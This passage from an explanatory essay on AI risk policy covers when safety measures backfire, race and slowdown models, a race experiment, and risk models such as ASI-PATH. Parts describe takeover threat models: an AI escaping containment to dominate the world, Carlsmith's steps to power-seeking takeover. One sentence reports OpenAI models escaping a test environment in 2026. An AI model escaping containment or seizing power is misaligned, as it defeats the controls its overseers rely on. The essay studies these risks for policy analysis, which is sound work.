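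Broken bones would keep the climber off the rock for a while, but a small AI failure would not obviously stop anyone from building more powerful systems. If development continued, the world would suffer the small failure and then the large one. Withholding a safety measure therefore helps only if the early failure changes what people do next, for instance by leading to a ban.

Some holists argue that people learn from failure, and that they learn more when the failure is more serious. The authors answer that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb, and that people and institutions may apply the lessons too slowly. They also consider an extreme version of the argument, in which a serious first failure ends all climbing forever. They call this "somewhat naive" but have no decisive argument against it. Cappelen and Hawthorne have since become more hopeful that an accident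 could lead to a ban.

People can also learn before anything fails. If a measure postpones failure by several years, researchers can use that time to make failure less likely. In the numerical example with m = 0.5, the measure does harm at s = 0.3, but it would help if the extra research raised s above about 0.43.

How much researchers would learn is itself unknown. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable systems, and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous, rather than only postponing failure. In the paper's main scenario, the most advanced system would pose about 57 times the monthly risk that the regulator allows, so safety research has to halve the risk almost six times to meet the limit. Each halving takes 2.9 months even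 if the laboratory uses all its computing power for safety, so meeting the limit takes at least 17.2 months. If the research were half as productive, it would take more than 34 months.

These figures are based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Researchers also need more time if methods that work on today's systems lose their value on later ones.

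AI also does good before it fails. With s at 0.3 and m at 0.5, the measure raises the expected loss by 0.9, so it would still be worthwhile if the extra years brought benefits of more than 0.9 on the same scale. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne accept this reasoning for air travel. They grant that maintenance checklists may have contributed to larger aircraft and deadlier crashes, but think the benefits of mass transport clearly outweigh this harm.

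They are more doubtful about AI, since a system that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus. This is a good reply to someone who thinks the benefits would make up for a final catastrophe, but it is less convincing about the years before the first failure. A virus that killed 10,000 people would itself be a failure, so by definition nothing that bad happens in those years. AI might still do a great deal of lesser harm during them, and anyone relying on the benefits would have to subtract that harm.

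### Measures that stop the climb

The third assumption is false of a measure that halts development. Someone who is sure the climber will fall should refuse to give her the chalk, but should also try to get her down. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne recognize this in their conclusion, which lists a ban on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies their argument might support. They argue against safety work that lets development continue, so supporters of a ban can accept the whole argument. However, a ban that later collapses may only postpone failure.

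*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith with two quantities that change over time. The safety range is how capable AI can become while people can still keep it safe, and the capability frontier is how capable the most advanced AI is. Safety research extends the range, and general AI research advances the frontier. Developers use evaluations to track both, and have to restrain development whenever the frontier is about to exceed the range.

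In this model, extending the safety range does harm only if it encourages developers to go beyond the extended range. Evaluations can prevent that, but only if companies stop when the results are bad. If a company treats every passed test as permission to build something larger, and the tests eventually miss a dangerous system, they will have postponed failure until the systems were larger.

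## Slowing development when rivals may not follow

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the development of more capable AI so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

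A single company can begin a slowdown on its own, unlike a ban. But even if it knows exactly how capable today's systems are, it may not know how slowing down would affect the danger or how its rivals would respond. Both are forms of option uncertainty, although the economists and philosophers who have modeled slowdowns do not use that term.

### State hazard and step hazard

Slowing development prolongs exposure to state hazard, the danger from systems already in use, which builds up with every month they run. It may reduce step hazard, the danger from developing more capable systems that may behave in unexpected ways, which builds up with every gain in capability. Nick Bostrom introduced the distinction in *Superintelligence*, as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) notes, and Toby Ord later called step hazard "transition risk".

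Hazards add up over a period, so the trade-off is easy to see. Suppose systems in use add 0.2 points of hazard a month, and developing them to a certain level adds another 6 points in all. A total of 10 points would mean a chance of catastrophe slightly below 10%.

| | 18 months | 36 months, step hazard halved | 36 months, step hazard cut to a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| State hazard | 3.6 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
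| Step hazard | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 9.6 | 10.2 | 9.2 |

Taking twice as long doubles the state part, so the slowdown helps only if the step part falls below 2.4 points, which requires more than halving it. How far it falls depends on what researchers would learn in the extra 18 months. Someone could know both hazards at today's pace and still not know which of the last two columns would describe the outcome of a slowdown.

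The example assumes that safety research does not make systems already in use any safer. If it does, the state part of the risk less than doubles, and a slowdown is easier to justify.

### The takeoff model

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models both hazards over a takeoff period, as the earlier *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* does. The period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The model tracks compute, capability and safety knowledge.

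Compute doubles every six months, whatever a laboratory does. At full speed, the laboratory puts 50% of it into capability research and 5% into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Quadrupling the compute for capability research only doubles the pace of progress. But AI also helps with the research, which makes it ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the beginning for the same compute. Safety knowledge, S, grows by 0.086 a month. The hazard at any moment is:

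Hazard per month = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard at the current level of capability, k is the step hazard per unit of capability, and v is the speed at which capability is rising. The last factor is how much safety knowledge reduces the hazard. A year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later capability level by about 0.36. During a pause v is zero, so there is no step hazard. State hazard continues but falls as safety knowledge grows.

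Several of the inputs are again judgments by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the takeoff takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan also assumes that state and step hazard contribute equally, and that three-quarters of the total arises in the second half of the capability range. AI passes through that half in only about three months.

A laboratory has to cut research drastically to slow down much, because compute keeps growing. Halving the research share lengthens the takeoff only from 18 months to about 22. The table compares the outcomes when three laboratories race with those when all three follow the common rule that best serves their joint interests.

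| | Share of compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Best common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The benefit of slowing down depends on the model's value for safety knowledge, 0.086. Gan chose this value so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The AI Futures Project had estimated a 40% risk under a regime in which outside assessors judge each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan therefore assumed that a pause helps, and used the model to calculate how much a longer slowdown would help.

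If safety knowledge grew a quarter more slowly, racing would carry an 89% risk and the best common rule a 7% risk. If it grew twice as fast, the risks would be 44% and 3.5%. A common slowdown is valuable across this range. But if safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and even the best common rule would be full speed.

The effect of a pause also depends on when it happens. The next table shows the effect of a one-month pause, calculated from Gan's parameters and assuming that compute also stops growing for that month. One point is again a hundredth of a unit of hazard.

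| When the pause comes | State hazard added | Later hazard removed |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.2 points | 11.4 points |
| Halfway up the capability range | 5.1 points | 8.6 points |
| Just before the end | 57 points | Almost none |

An early pause is very worthwhile because current systems are fairly safe and all the dangerous development is still to come. A late pause leaves extremely dangerous systems in use, and there is little left to gain from pausing.

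### Bostrom's case for a late pause

Bostrom (2026) argues for almost the opposite timing. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. It assumes that they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. Under these assumptions, launching superintelligence immediately would give them a longer life expectancy than never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

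That comparison leaves out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer. On Bostrom's figures, the average person has a one-in-forty chance of dying during each year of waiting. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by about two percentage points, since 97.5% of an 82% chance of survival is roughly 80%. An early launch is favored if safety improves very fast, because little risk soon remains, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. The best delay is usually less than ten years, though it can be much longer if the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly.

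Bostrom assumes that safety research advances fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In Gan's model, by contrast, safety knowledge grows at the same rate throughout.

The two models also differ in how dangerous a finished system is during the pause. Gan's state hazard applies to systems in use, whereas Bostrom imagines researchers testing the system in a constrained environment. If the constraints hold, a late pause could add little risk. The escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment in July 2026 is a reason not to rely on the constraints holding. Bostrom also warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good, and that the world may become more dangerous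 around the time of the pause, for instance because specialized AI makes biological weapons easier to produce.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A note at the head of the paper's online version acknowledges that it leaves out important factors, including the perspective of minimizing existential risk. This omission matters a great deal because, if future generations count, a delay of several decades is worth accepting for even a slight reduction in the risk of extinction.

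Another limitation is that a single decision-maker sets the date. A company with a rival three months behind cannot pause for a year and still be first.

### Racing to the precipice

The best-known early model of such a race, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, appeared in a journal in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates it. In the model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions take time. The team with the highest score wins, and its level of safety is the probability of avoiding disaster.

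A team that wins without a disaster gets 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. If another team wins safely, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the winner, so when e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

If the leader is ahead by Δ in capability and chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing safety below s − Δ. The runner-up is better off losing if s − Δ is less than (1 − e) × s, so the leader can choose safety up to Δ/e without being overtaken, and can be completely safe if Δ is at least e.

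If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average risk of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five, since the gap between the top two tends to shrink as more teams enter. If capabilities range from 0 to 4, so that precautions matter less to the result, the risk with two teams falls to 23%. Letting teams know how close their rivals are can increase the risk.

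Sharing the prize reduces the effective enmity between teams. Bova and colleagues study a commitment by companies to donate part of any enormous profits. If the winner gives away half the prize, and every team values the donation as highly as winning, the effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. The risk in the first example then drops from 67% to about 42%.

### When only one laboratory slows down

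In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its safety once. Gan's three laboratories also choose a fixed pace, but his model shows how much danger one laboratory can remove by itself. The laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and a laboratory that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning it.

Each laboratory bears only part of the extra danger it creates by moving faster but keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if this removes at least 8.3 points of hazard, whereas under the best common rule laboratories would accept a month's delay to remove 0.25 points. Most of the difference comes from the contest for the prize. But Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would put half of their compute into research, so the result is not independent evidence of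 what drives real companies.

| Research share of the laboratory that slows down | Rivals' response, from 50% | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three slow down equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

One laboratory acting alone achieves a little over a quarter of what a common rule would. Near the point where all three laboratories are equal, its rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of a laboratory's value and speed up if it is small. Gan's main example lies exactly on the boundary between these two cases.

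In Gan's model, a laboratory that slows down reduces the risk however its rivals respond, though their response affects how much. If one laboratory slowed to 0.06% and its rivals stayed at 50%, Gan's figures imply a risk of about 61%. If the rivals sped up to the maximum of 95%, the risk would be about 68%, still below the 75% from racing. The risk falls in both cases because the model attributes a third of the danger to each laboratory, and the one that slows down removes nearly all of its own third. If the danger came mainly from whichever laboratory was first, slowing down alone might achieve nothing.

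A promise to slow down would not last in this model, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. The accord that company heads signed with President Trump in September 2026 requires safety controls and audits but sets no limit on how fast laboratories develop AI, so Gan expects them to race as fast as before.

Gan finds that complete openness would work as well as a common rule. If every laboratory published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own contributions. Actual releases are late and incomplete, and they reach foreign rivals.

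### Does a shared catastrophe deter anyone?

One might expect companies to be more careful when the possible catastrophe is worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that they will not be, if it would harm everyone equally. In its model, the first player to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are:

Leader = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

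Follower = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

V is the value of the AI, π the probability that it is aligned, and S the follower's share of the value. D is the loss that each player suffers in a catastrophe, and I is the leader's investment. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the advantage of leading:

Leader − Follower = (1 − 2S) × π × V − I

D drops out of the comparison between leading and following. If V is 100, π is 80%, I is 10, D is 1,000 and the winner takes everything, the leader can expect −130 and the follower −200. Both would prefer to lead, although deploying the system does more harm than good on average. If D doubles, the payoffs become −330 and −400, and leading is still better by 70.

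The paper calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region", which runs from 12.5 to 262.5 in the example. Below it, the AI is not worth the investment even to a leader, and above it, deployment has a positive expected value. Doubling D raises the upper limit to 512.5, so players deploy against their own interests over a wider range of values when the catastrophe is worse.

According to the paper, a nuclear standoff is different because a side that holds back can expect to survive. The more destructive a war would be, the more reason that side has not to strike.

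The result for AI depends on several assumptions. A catastrophe must be equally bad for both players and equally likely whoever deploys. The winner must take more than half of the value, since leading has no advantage if the value is split equally. Most importantly, somebody must be about to deploy, because the calculation compares leading only with following.

Suppose instead that the rival might also wait, and that both players get 0 if neither deploys. With D at 1,000, deploying is worth −130, and waiting is worth −200 multiplied by the probability that the rival deploys. A player should deploy only if this probability is above 65%. With D at 2,000, the probability must be above 82.5%, so a worse catastrophe does deter a player who thinks the rival may wait.

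The paper cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which restraint is stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. It replies that this model describes a choice before the race begins, whereas the rival now accelerates by default. The two models therefore differ on how likely a rival is to hold back, which can't be determined by algebra.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause development at any time, and each can see how capable the other's AI is. Safety advances at a steady rate. There is no danger as long as the more capable AI stays at or below the level that is currently safe. Above that level, either firm's AI could cause a disaster that ends the profits of both.

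Here the leading firm can remove the shared danger by pausing until safety catches up, so the danger does not cancel out. In one of the paper's examples, safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If racing carries an effective hazard below 0.5 per unit of time, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are possible. Above 1, the firms can sustain a safe pace, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

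In this middle range, a firm's best choice depends on how its rival would respond. With a hazard of 0.9, a firm that gives up a small lead by slowing down until its rival catches up has a payoff of 0.3396 if the rival then keeps racing, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. If the rival responds by pacing too, slowing down is the better choice. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain.

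### The case against racing

*Against racing to AGI* considers rival states, especially the United States and China. Many supporters of racing believe that the first state to control artificial general intelligence (AGI) could dominate all the others. They therefore see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper represents this view with a table of payoffs and then revises the table twice. The figures here are the payoffs for one of the two states.

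| | Supporters' view | After adding the dangers of racing | After doubting that the winner would dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first revision reflects dangers that aligning AI would not remove. A state could use aligned AI to oppress people, or a rival could start a war to avoid being dominated. AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence by making it easier to find submarines and missiles. The second revision reflects doubt that anyone could get far enough ahead, since rivals can steal or copy models and sabotage data centers.

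The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but in the last column racing is still as good for a state as holding back if its rival holds back, and better if the rival races. The column therefore gives a state no reason to hold back. The case for restraint has to depend on the paper's other claim, that a state which holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

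A state can have good reason to hold back without being sure that its rival will follow. Suppose the rival would race with probability p if the state races and q if it does not. With the payoffs in the last column, racing is worth 3 − 2p and holding back is worth 3 − 3q, so holding back is better if q is less than two-thirds of p. If p is 90%, q must be below 60%. With the supporters' payoffs, q would have to be below about 27%. These thresholds are illustrations, because the paper's numbers are meant only as a ranking.

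The paper takes no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. It mentions that a catastrophe such as extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If so, the payoff when both race could fall below 0, in which case holding back would be better even if the rival were certain to race.

### An experiment with people

There is little direct evidence on how people respond to a rival's restraint. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play a race between two companies and analyzed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, both players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the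 fifth and each later round. Whoever was in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

Winners who had used unsafe development could lose everything they had earned in the race. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum probability that differed between groups.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices from the second round on |
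|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

The researchers had predicted that players would be more cautious when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. The rules may partly explain this, because a small amount of unsafe development carries little risk. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum, a player who develops unsafely in one round against a rival who never does wins the whole prize, with a 10% risk of losing it. The researchers had also measured players' general willingness to take risks beforehand, using a choice of gambles, but it did not predict their choices in the race.

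A rival's previous move was a much better predictor of a player's choice. In the simpler analyses, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were more than twice as high if the rival had just chosen it.

Players who fell behind also chose unsafe development more often, but the evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The effect was clearest when both players had chosen safe development in the previous round. Each step behind then raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was only just statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another. Players who had just made an unsafe choice were, if anything, more likely to repeat it when they were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned comparisons had found nothing.

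Only the winner bore the risk in this experiment, so the results do not show whether a shared catastrophe would deter anyone. The players also had only a few pounds at stake. Still, the results are some evidence that rivals copy each other's recklessness and perhaps restraint.

### Slow down or stay in front?

The best argument for slowing down is that it leaves more time for work that has to be finished before powerful AI arrives. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Legislation and treaties also take time, which better AI can shorten only a little. *Against racing to AGI* adds that a state which races may convince its rival that racing is necessary, and so cause the race it feared. On Gan's figures, slowing down reduces the danger even if nobody follows.

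The opposing argument is strongest for a developer that really is more careful than its rivals. If it slows down alone, a less careful company may build the most dangerous systems first. Its safety researchers may also lose access to the most advanced AI, as they might under a failed ban. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a large enough lead allows the winner to be completely safe. A leader can also set an example for the industry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* attributes to Amodei the argument that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence safety standards.

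The same paper shows that this argument can fail when a developer thinks its own AI is more likely to be aligned than its rival's, because the catastrophe no longer cancels out of the comparison. The advantage of leading grows by D × (π of its own AI − π of the rival's). In the earlier example, a developer that rates its own chance of alignment at 80% and its rival's at 70% gains another 100 points from going first. A worse catastrophe therefore gives the developer more reason to hurry. If each developer believes its own AI is more likely to be aligned, both hurry, even though at least one of them is wrong.

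Racing may also use up the safety advantage that was supposed to justify it. The next table compares a careful developer's choices using invented numbers.

| Choice and response | Chance that the careful developer is first | Risk if it is first | Risk if the rival is first | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to stay in front | 80% | 30% | 40% | 32% |
| Slow down, and the rival does not react | 30% | 20% | 40% | 34% |
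| Slow down, and the rival becomes more careful | 30% | 20% | 30% | 27% |

If the rival does not react, the careful developer should race. But slowing down is better if doing so reduces the risk from the rival's AI from 40% to below about 37%. Two companies could agree about how safe each of them is today and still choose differently because they expect slightly different reactions.

Both arguments imply that a developer with a comfortable lead should use it to work on safety instead of extending it. To do this, the developer needs to know how large its lead is. Rivals may have unreleased models that are much more capable than their public ones, or may have stolen the leader's models.

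A developer can also slow down provisionally and speed up again if its rivals do not follow. Fudenberg and Koh show that whether this works depends on how soon firms can see what their rivals are building. If internal models stay hidden until deployment, a firm that speeds up can build a lead before anyone responds. In that case, firms facing a moderate shared danger can keep to a safe pace only if the delay before deployment is short, but if the danger is high enough, they can do so however long the delay is.

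## Risk models that include interventions, and the value of testing a measure first

A developer deciding whether to slow down and a government considering a ban both need to know the risk under each option. In older industries, risk analysts often calculate such risks from a diagram of the events that could lead to an accident. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a diagram of this kind for AI, with safety measures added. Its model, ASI-PATH, is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), which the paper defines as AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects.

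### ASI-PATH

The main part of ASI-PATH is a fault tree, which has the accident at the top and its possible causes below. Causes are joined by an AND gate if all of them must occur to produce the event above, or by an OR gate if any one is enough. If two independent causes each have a 50% chance of occurring, the event above them has a 25% chance with an AND gate and a 75% chance with an OR gate. Fault trees were first used on a large scale in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

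ASI-PATH has six conditions that must all hold before AI causes a catastrophe:

- Superintelligence is possible through AI that improves itself.
- People build a "seed AI" that can start this process.
- Containment fails, so the AI becomes powerful enough to dominate the world.
- People fail to give the AI safe goals.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from causing a catastrophe.

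Preventing any one of these is enough for safety, just as any one layer is enough in the four-layer model.

Barrett and Baum added safety measures by using an influence diagram, in which an arrow from one node to another means the first affects the probability of the second. Some nodes are decisions, whose values people choose. ASI-PATH has five decision nodes: review boards for risky research, support for safety research, enhancing human abilities, confining AI, and using some AI systems to restrain others.

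A review board would assess research projects and could forbid dangerous ones, direct money away from them or set rules for publication. In the diagram, a separate arrow runs from the board to each route by which people might build a seed AI, because the board may affect some routes more than others. An AI partly modeled on the human brain might require a large project that a board could easily find, whereas a networked AI might emerge from existing infrastructure such as the internet. Another arrow runs from the board to the possibility that developers build a superintelligence without containment, since a board could require it.

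Barrett and Baum give no probabilities because they considered many of them too uncertain, but an example with invented ones can show how the board changes probabilities higher in the tree. Suppose there are only two routes to a seed AI, a brain-like design with a 30% chance of success and a networked one with a 20% chance, and that they are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. If the board cuts the first chance to 10%, the combined chance falls to 28%. If the board has no effect on the other five conditions, the risk of catastrophe falls in the same proportion.

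The board could also do harm in this model. If researchers whose projects it rejects move to the networked route and double that route's chance of success to 40%, the total rises to 46%. An arrow shows only that a decision affects an event, so an analyst can enter a harmful effect as easily as a helpful one.

Barrett and Baum say that a review board might fail to help because it misjudges a project, lacks authority abroad or overlooks secret work, but they don't mention ways a board could do harm. They do recognize that other measures could backfire. Enhanced humans, for example, might build an unsafe superintelligence. But in their diagram, the arrows from human enhancement lead only to the limits on a slow "takeoff" (the rise from seed AI to superintelligence), where enhancement should help, and not to the creation of a seed AI. They say that their set of arrows is incomplete, but anyone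 who added numbers to the diagram as published would count the benefit of human enhancement and miss this danger.

A board could also do harm by delaying the seed AI. According to Barrett and Baum, a seed AI built earlier might improve more slowly and be easier to contain, but one built later would leave more time to design safe goals. A board that only delays the seed AI could therefore make containment less likely to work and safe goals more likely. The fault tree has no dates, so it does not show which effect is larger.

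ASI-PATH represents one form of option uncertainty explicitly. Barrett and Baum did not know whether safe goals require both measures built into the seed AI and corrections during takeoff, or whether either would be enough. They labeled the gate "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each version a probability. Which version is correct could determine whether a research program is worth funding. Suppose corrections during takeoff have a 90% chance of failing, and the program would cut the chance that the built-in measures fail from 50% to 30%. If either kind of measure is enough, the program lowers the overall chance of failure from 45% to 27%. If both are necessary, it lowers it only from 95% to 93%.

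### The Analytica model

An interactive model from 2023 does contain probabilities. Members of the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project built it in Analytica, a program that turns influence diagrams into calculations. The model is based on a report in which Joe Carlsmith broke the risk from power-seeking AI into six statements. The statements are roughly that people will be able to build AI systems that plan and understand their strategic position, that people will have strong incentives to do so, that aligning such systems will be hard, that misaligned systems will cause enormous damage, that these systems will take over, and that the takeover will be an existential catastrophe. The risk is the product of the six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier statements being true.

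Carlsmith's own estimates gave a risk of 5%, and the median among experts who reviewed the report was about 9%, though they disagreed widely. Users of the Analytica model can enter new estimates, adopt one expert's, or give each expert a weight. The model can also fit a curve to the experts' answers on each of the six statements, then repeatedly draw one value from each curve and multiply the six values together. In one version of this calculation, about one expert in ten would put the risk above 17%, and one in twenty above 27%.

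The user can then mix in an "outside view", which comes from comparing the argument with broader classes of prediction, such as earlier warnings of extinction. One consideration is "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avert a disaster they have been warned about. A warning describes what will happen if nobody acts, so a forecaster who treats it as a prediction will overestimate the risk.

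The median can be misleading when a risk model combines uncertain inputs. In the Analytica model, widening the range around each of Carlsmith's estimates lowered the median risk from 5% to about 0.75% but hardly changed the mean. Suppose, as a simpler example, that a catastrophe requires two things, and the probability of each is independently equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The product can be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, so the median is 9%, but the mean is 25%, the same as if both probabilities were known to be 50%. Someone who maximizes expected utility should use the mean, and so should not treat the lower median as a lower risk.

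The mean of the product does change if the inputs are related. If it is equally likely that both probabilities are 10% or both are 90%, the product is either 1% or 81%, and its mean is 41%. The Analytica model treats its six inputs as independent, although its builders doubt that they are.

The model does not give the risk under each intervention. Its builders hoped such models would help people estimate the value of safety policies, but theirs has no node for a policy. To compare a review board with no review board, a user would have to enter all six probabilities twice. The model would then show that the board does harm if the user's estimates implied it, but it would not help the user make those estimates. The experts' answers would not help much either, since each reflects whatever policies that expert expected.

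Experts who disagree widely about the total risk may still agree about a measure. An expert who thinks the measure would lower the risk from 2% to 1% and one who thinks it would lower the risk from 40% to 20% both have reason to support it.

### Why current models are hard to use for ranking measures

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) argues that a risk model has to combine scenarios, which trace the steps from a source of danger to a harm, with estimates of how likely and how severe that harm is. Decisions about trade-offs require the estimates, but estimates made without scenarios leave out parts of the risk. ASI-PATH has detailed scenarios but no estimates. The Analytica model has estimates, but its six steps are so broad that it is hard to say where a particular safeguard would act.

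Most published estimates are even further from what a regulator needs. Touzet and colleagues point out that these estimates are mainly scores of what AI systems can do, which are inputs to a risk model, not results. A score for finding software flaws does not show who would use that ability, whom they would attack or how much damage would follow. A measure that helps companies repair flaws faster could greatly reduce the damage without changing the score.

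Touzet and colleagues also find that published work on quantifying risk tends to overlook how events depend on one another. This omission can distort a ranking of safeguards that fail under the same conditions, and many alignment techniques may fail together in this way.

In one arrangement they suggest, developers would model the risk, independent experts would check the models, and regulators would compare the results with a limit set in advance. The comparison could show whether a system is safe enough to release. A regulator choosing between two ways of making the system safer would need a separate result for each.

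Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, similarly conclude that research on catastrophic risk from AI is still mostly qualitative. It has few methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios or comparing their importance, so it is hard to use for deciding which mitigations should come first. When researchers disagree about how events are connected or how likely they are, they usually discuss the disagreement in words or add another scenario. Neither approach shows how much the disagreement matters to a choice.

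The nuclear industry's methods do not transfer easily to AI, because they depend on engineers being able to list the ways a system might fail. AI systems work in open-ended settings and can produce errors that are hard to recognize. Jackson and colleagues see more promise in Bayesian networks, which record how the probability of each event depends on others and can be updated as evidence comes in. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed them, also worked out rules for predicting the effects of deliberate interventions. These rules give the causal probabilities, rather than the evidential ones, needed to decide on a measure.

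Someone still has to supply the probabilities in a network, and there are many of them. A yes-or-no event that depends on three other yes-or-no events requires eight probabilities, one for each combination. Adding a safety measure as a fourth influence doubles this to sixteen. The eight new probabilities describe what would happen with the measure in place, which nobody has yet observed. In ASI-PATH, a single measure, support for safety research, affects 30 nodes, and Barrett and Baum allow a different effect on each.

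### What a test is worth

Testing a measure before adopting it can supply some of the missing evidence. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and a government is considering a measure that would lower it to 6% if it works and raise it to 14% if it backfires. The government thinks there is a 60% chance that it works. Adopting it untested gives an expected risk of:

0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 14% = 9.2%

This is better than 10%, so a government that has to decide now should adopt the measure. If it could first find out for certain what the measure would do, it would adopt a working measure and reject a harmful one:

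0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 10% = 7.6%

The value of information is how much the expected result improves if the government learns something before choosing. Perfect knowledge is worth 1.6 percentage points here, the difference between 9.2% and 7.6%.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose every working measure passes the test, but so do half of the harmful ones. The measure then has an 80% chance of passing, made up of 60% from the case where it works and 20% from the case where it is harmful. If it passes, there is a 75% chance that it works, and adopting it gives a risk of 0.75 × 6% + 0.25 × 14%, or 8%. If it fails, it is certainly harmful, and the government keeps the risk of 10%. The expected risk before the test is:

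0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 10% = 8.4%

The test is worth 0.8 points, half as much as perfect knowledge. It would be worth 1.2 points if a quarter of harmful measures passed, and nothing if all of them passed.

The value of the same test also depends on what the government believed beforehand.

| Chance that the measure works | Risk without a test | Risk with the imperfect test | Risk with perfect knowledge |
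|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 10% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| 60% | 9.2% | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| 90% | 6.8% | 6.6% | 6.4% |

A test has value only if at least one possible result would change the government's choice. Testing is most useful when the government is evenly divided. If the government thinks the measure has a 90% chance of working, it would probably adopt it anyway. At 30%, the imperfect test is useless, because the government would reject even a measure that passed, which would have only a 46% chance of working.

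For the same reason, a better estimate of the baseline may have no value. If the measure either raises or lowers the risk by four percentage points regardless of the baseline, learning that the baseline is 15% instead of 10% does not help the government decide whether to adopt it.

Testing can also add risk by delaying the measure. If testing takes a year, and a year without the measure adds one percentage point to the risk, the expected risk with the imperfect test is 9.4%, and the government should adopt the measure untested. Some measures are also very hard to test. A ban in one country, for example, would show little about a worldwide ban, because researchers could move abroad. Finally, the calculation assumes the 60% figure, and governments may not be able to agree on one.

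### Testing Claude Mythos 5.2

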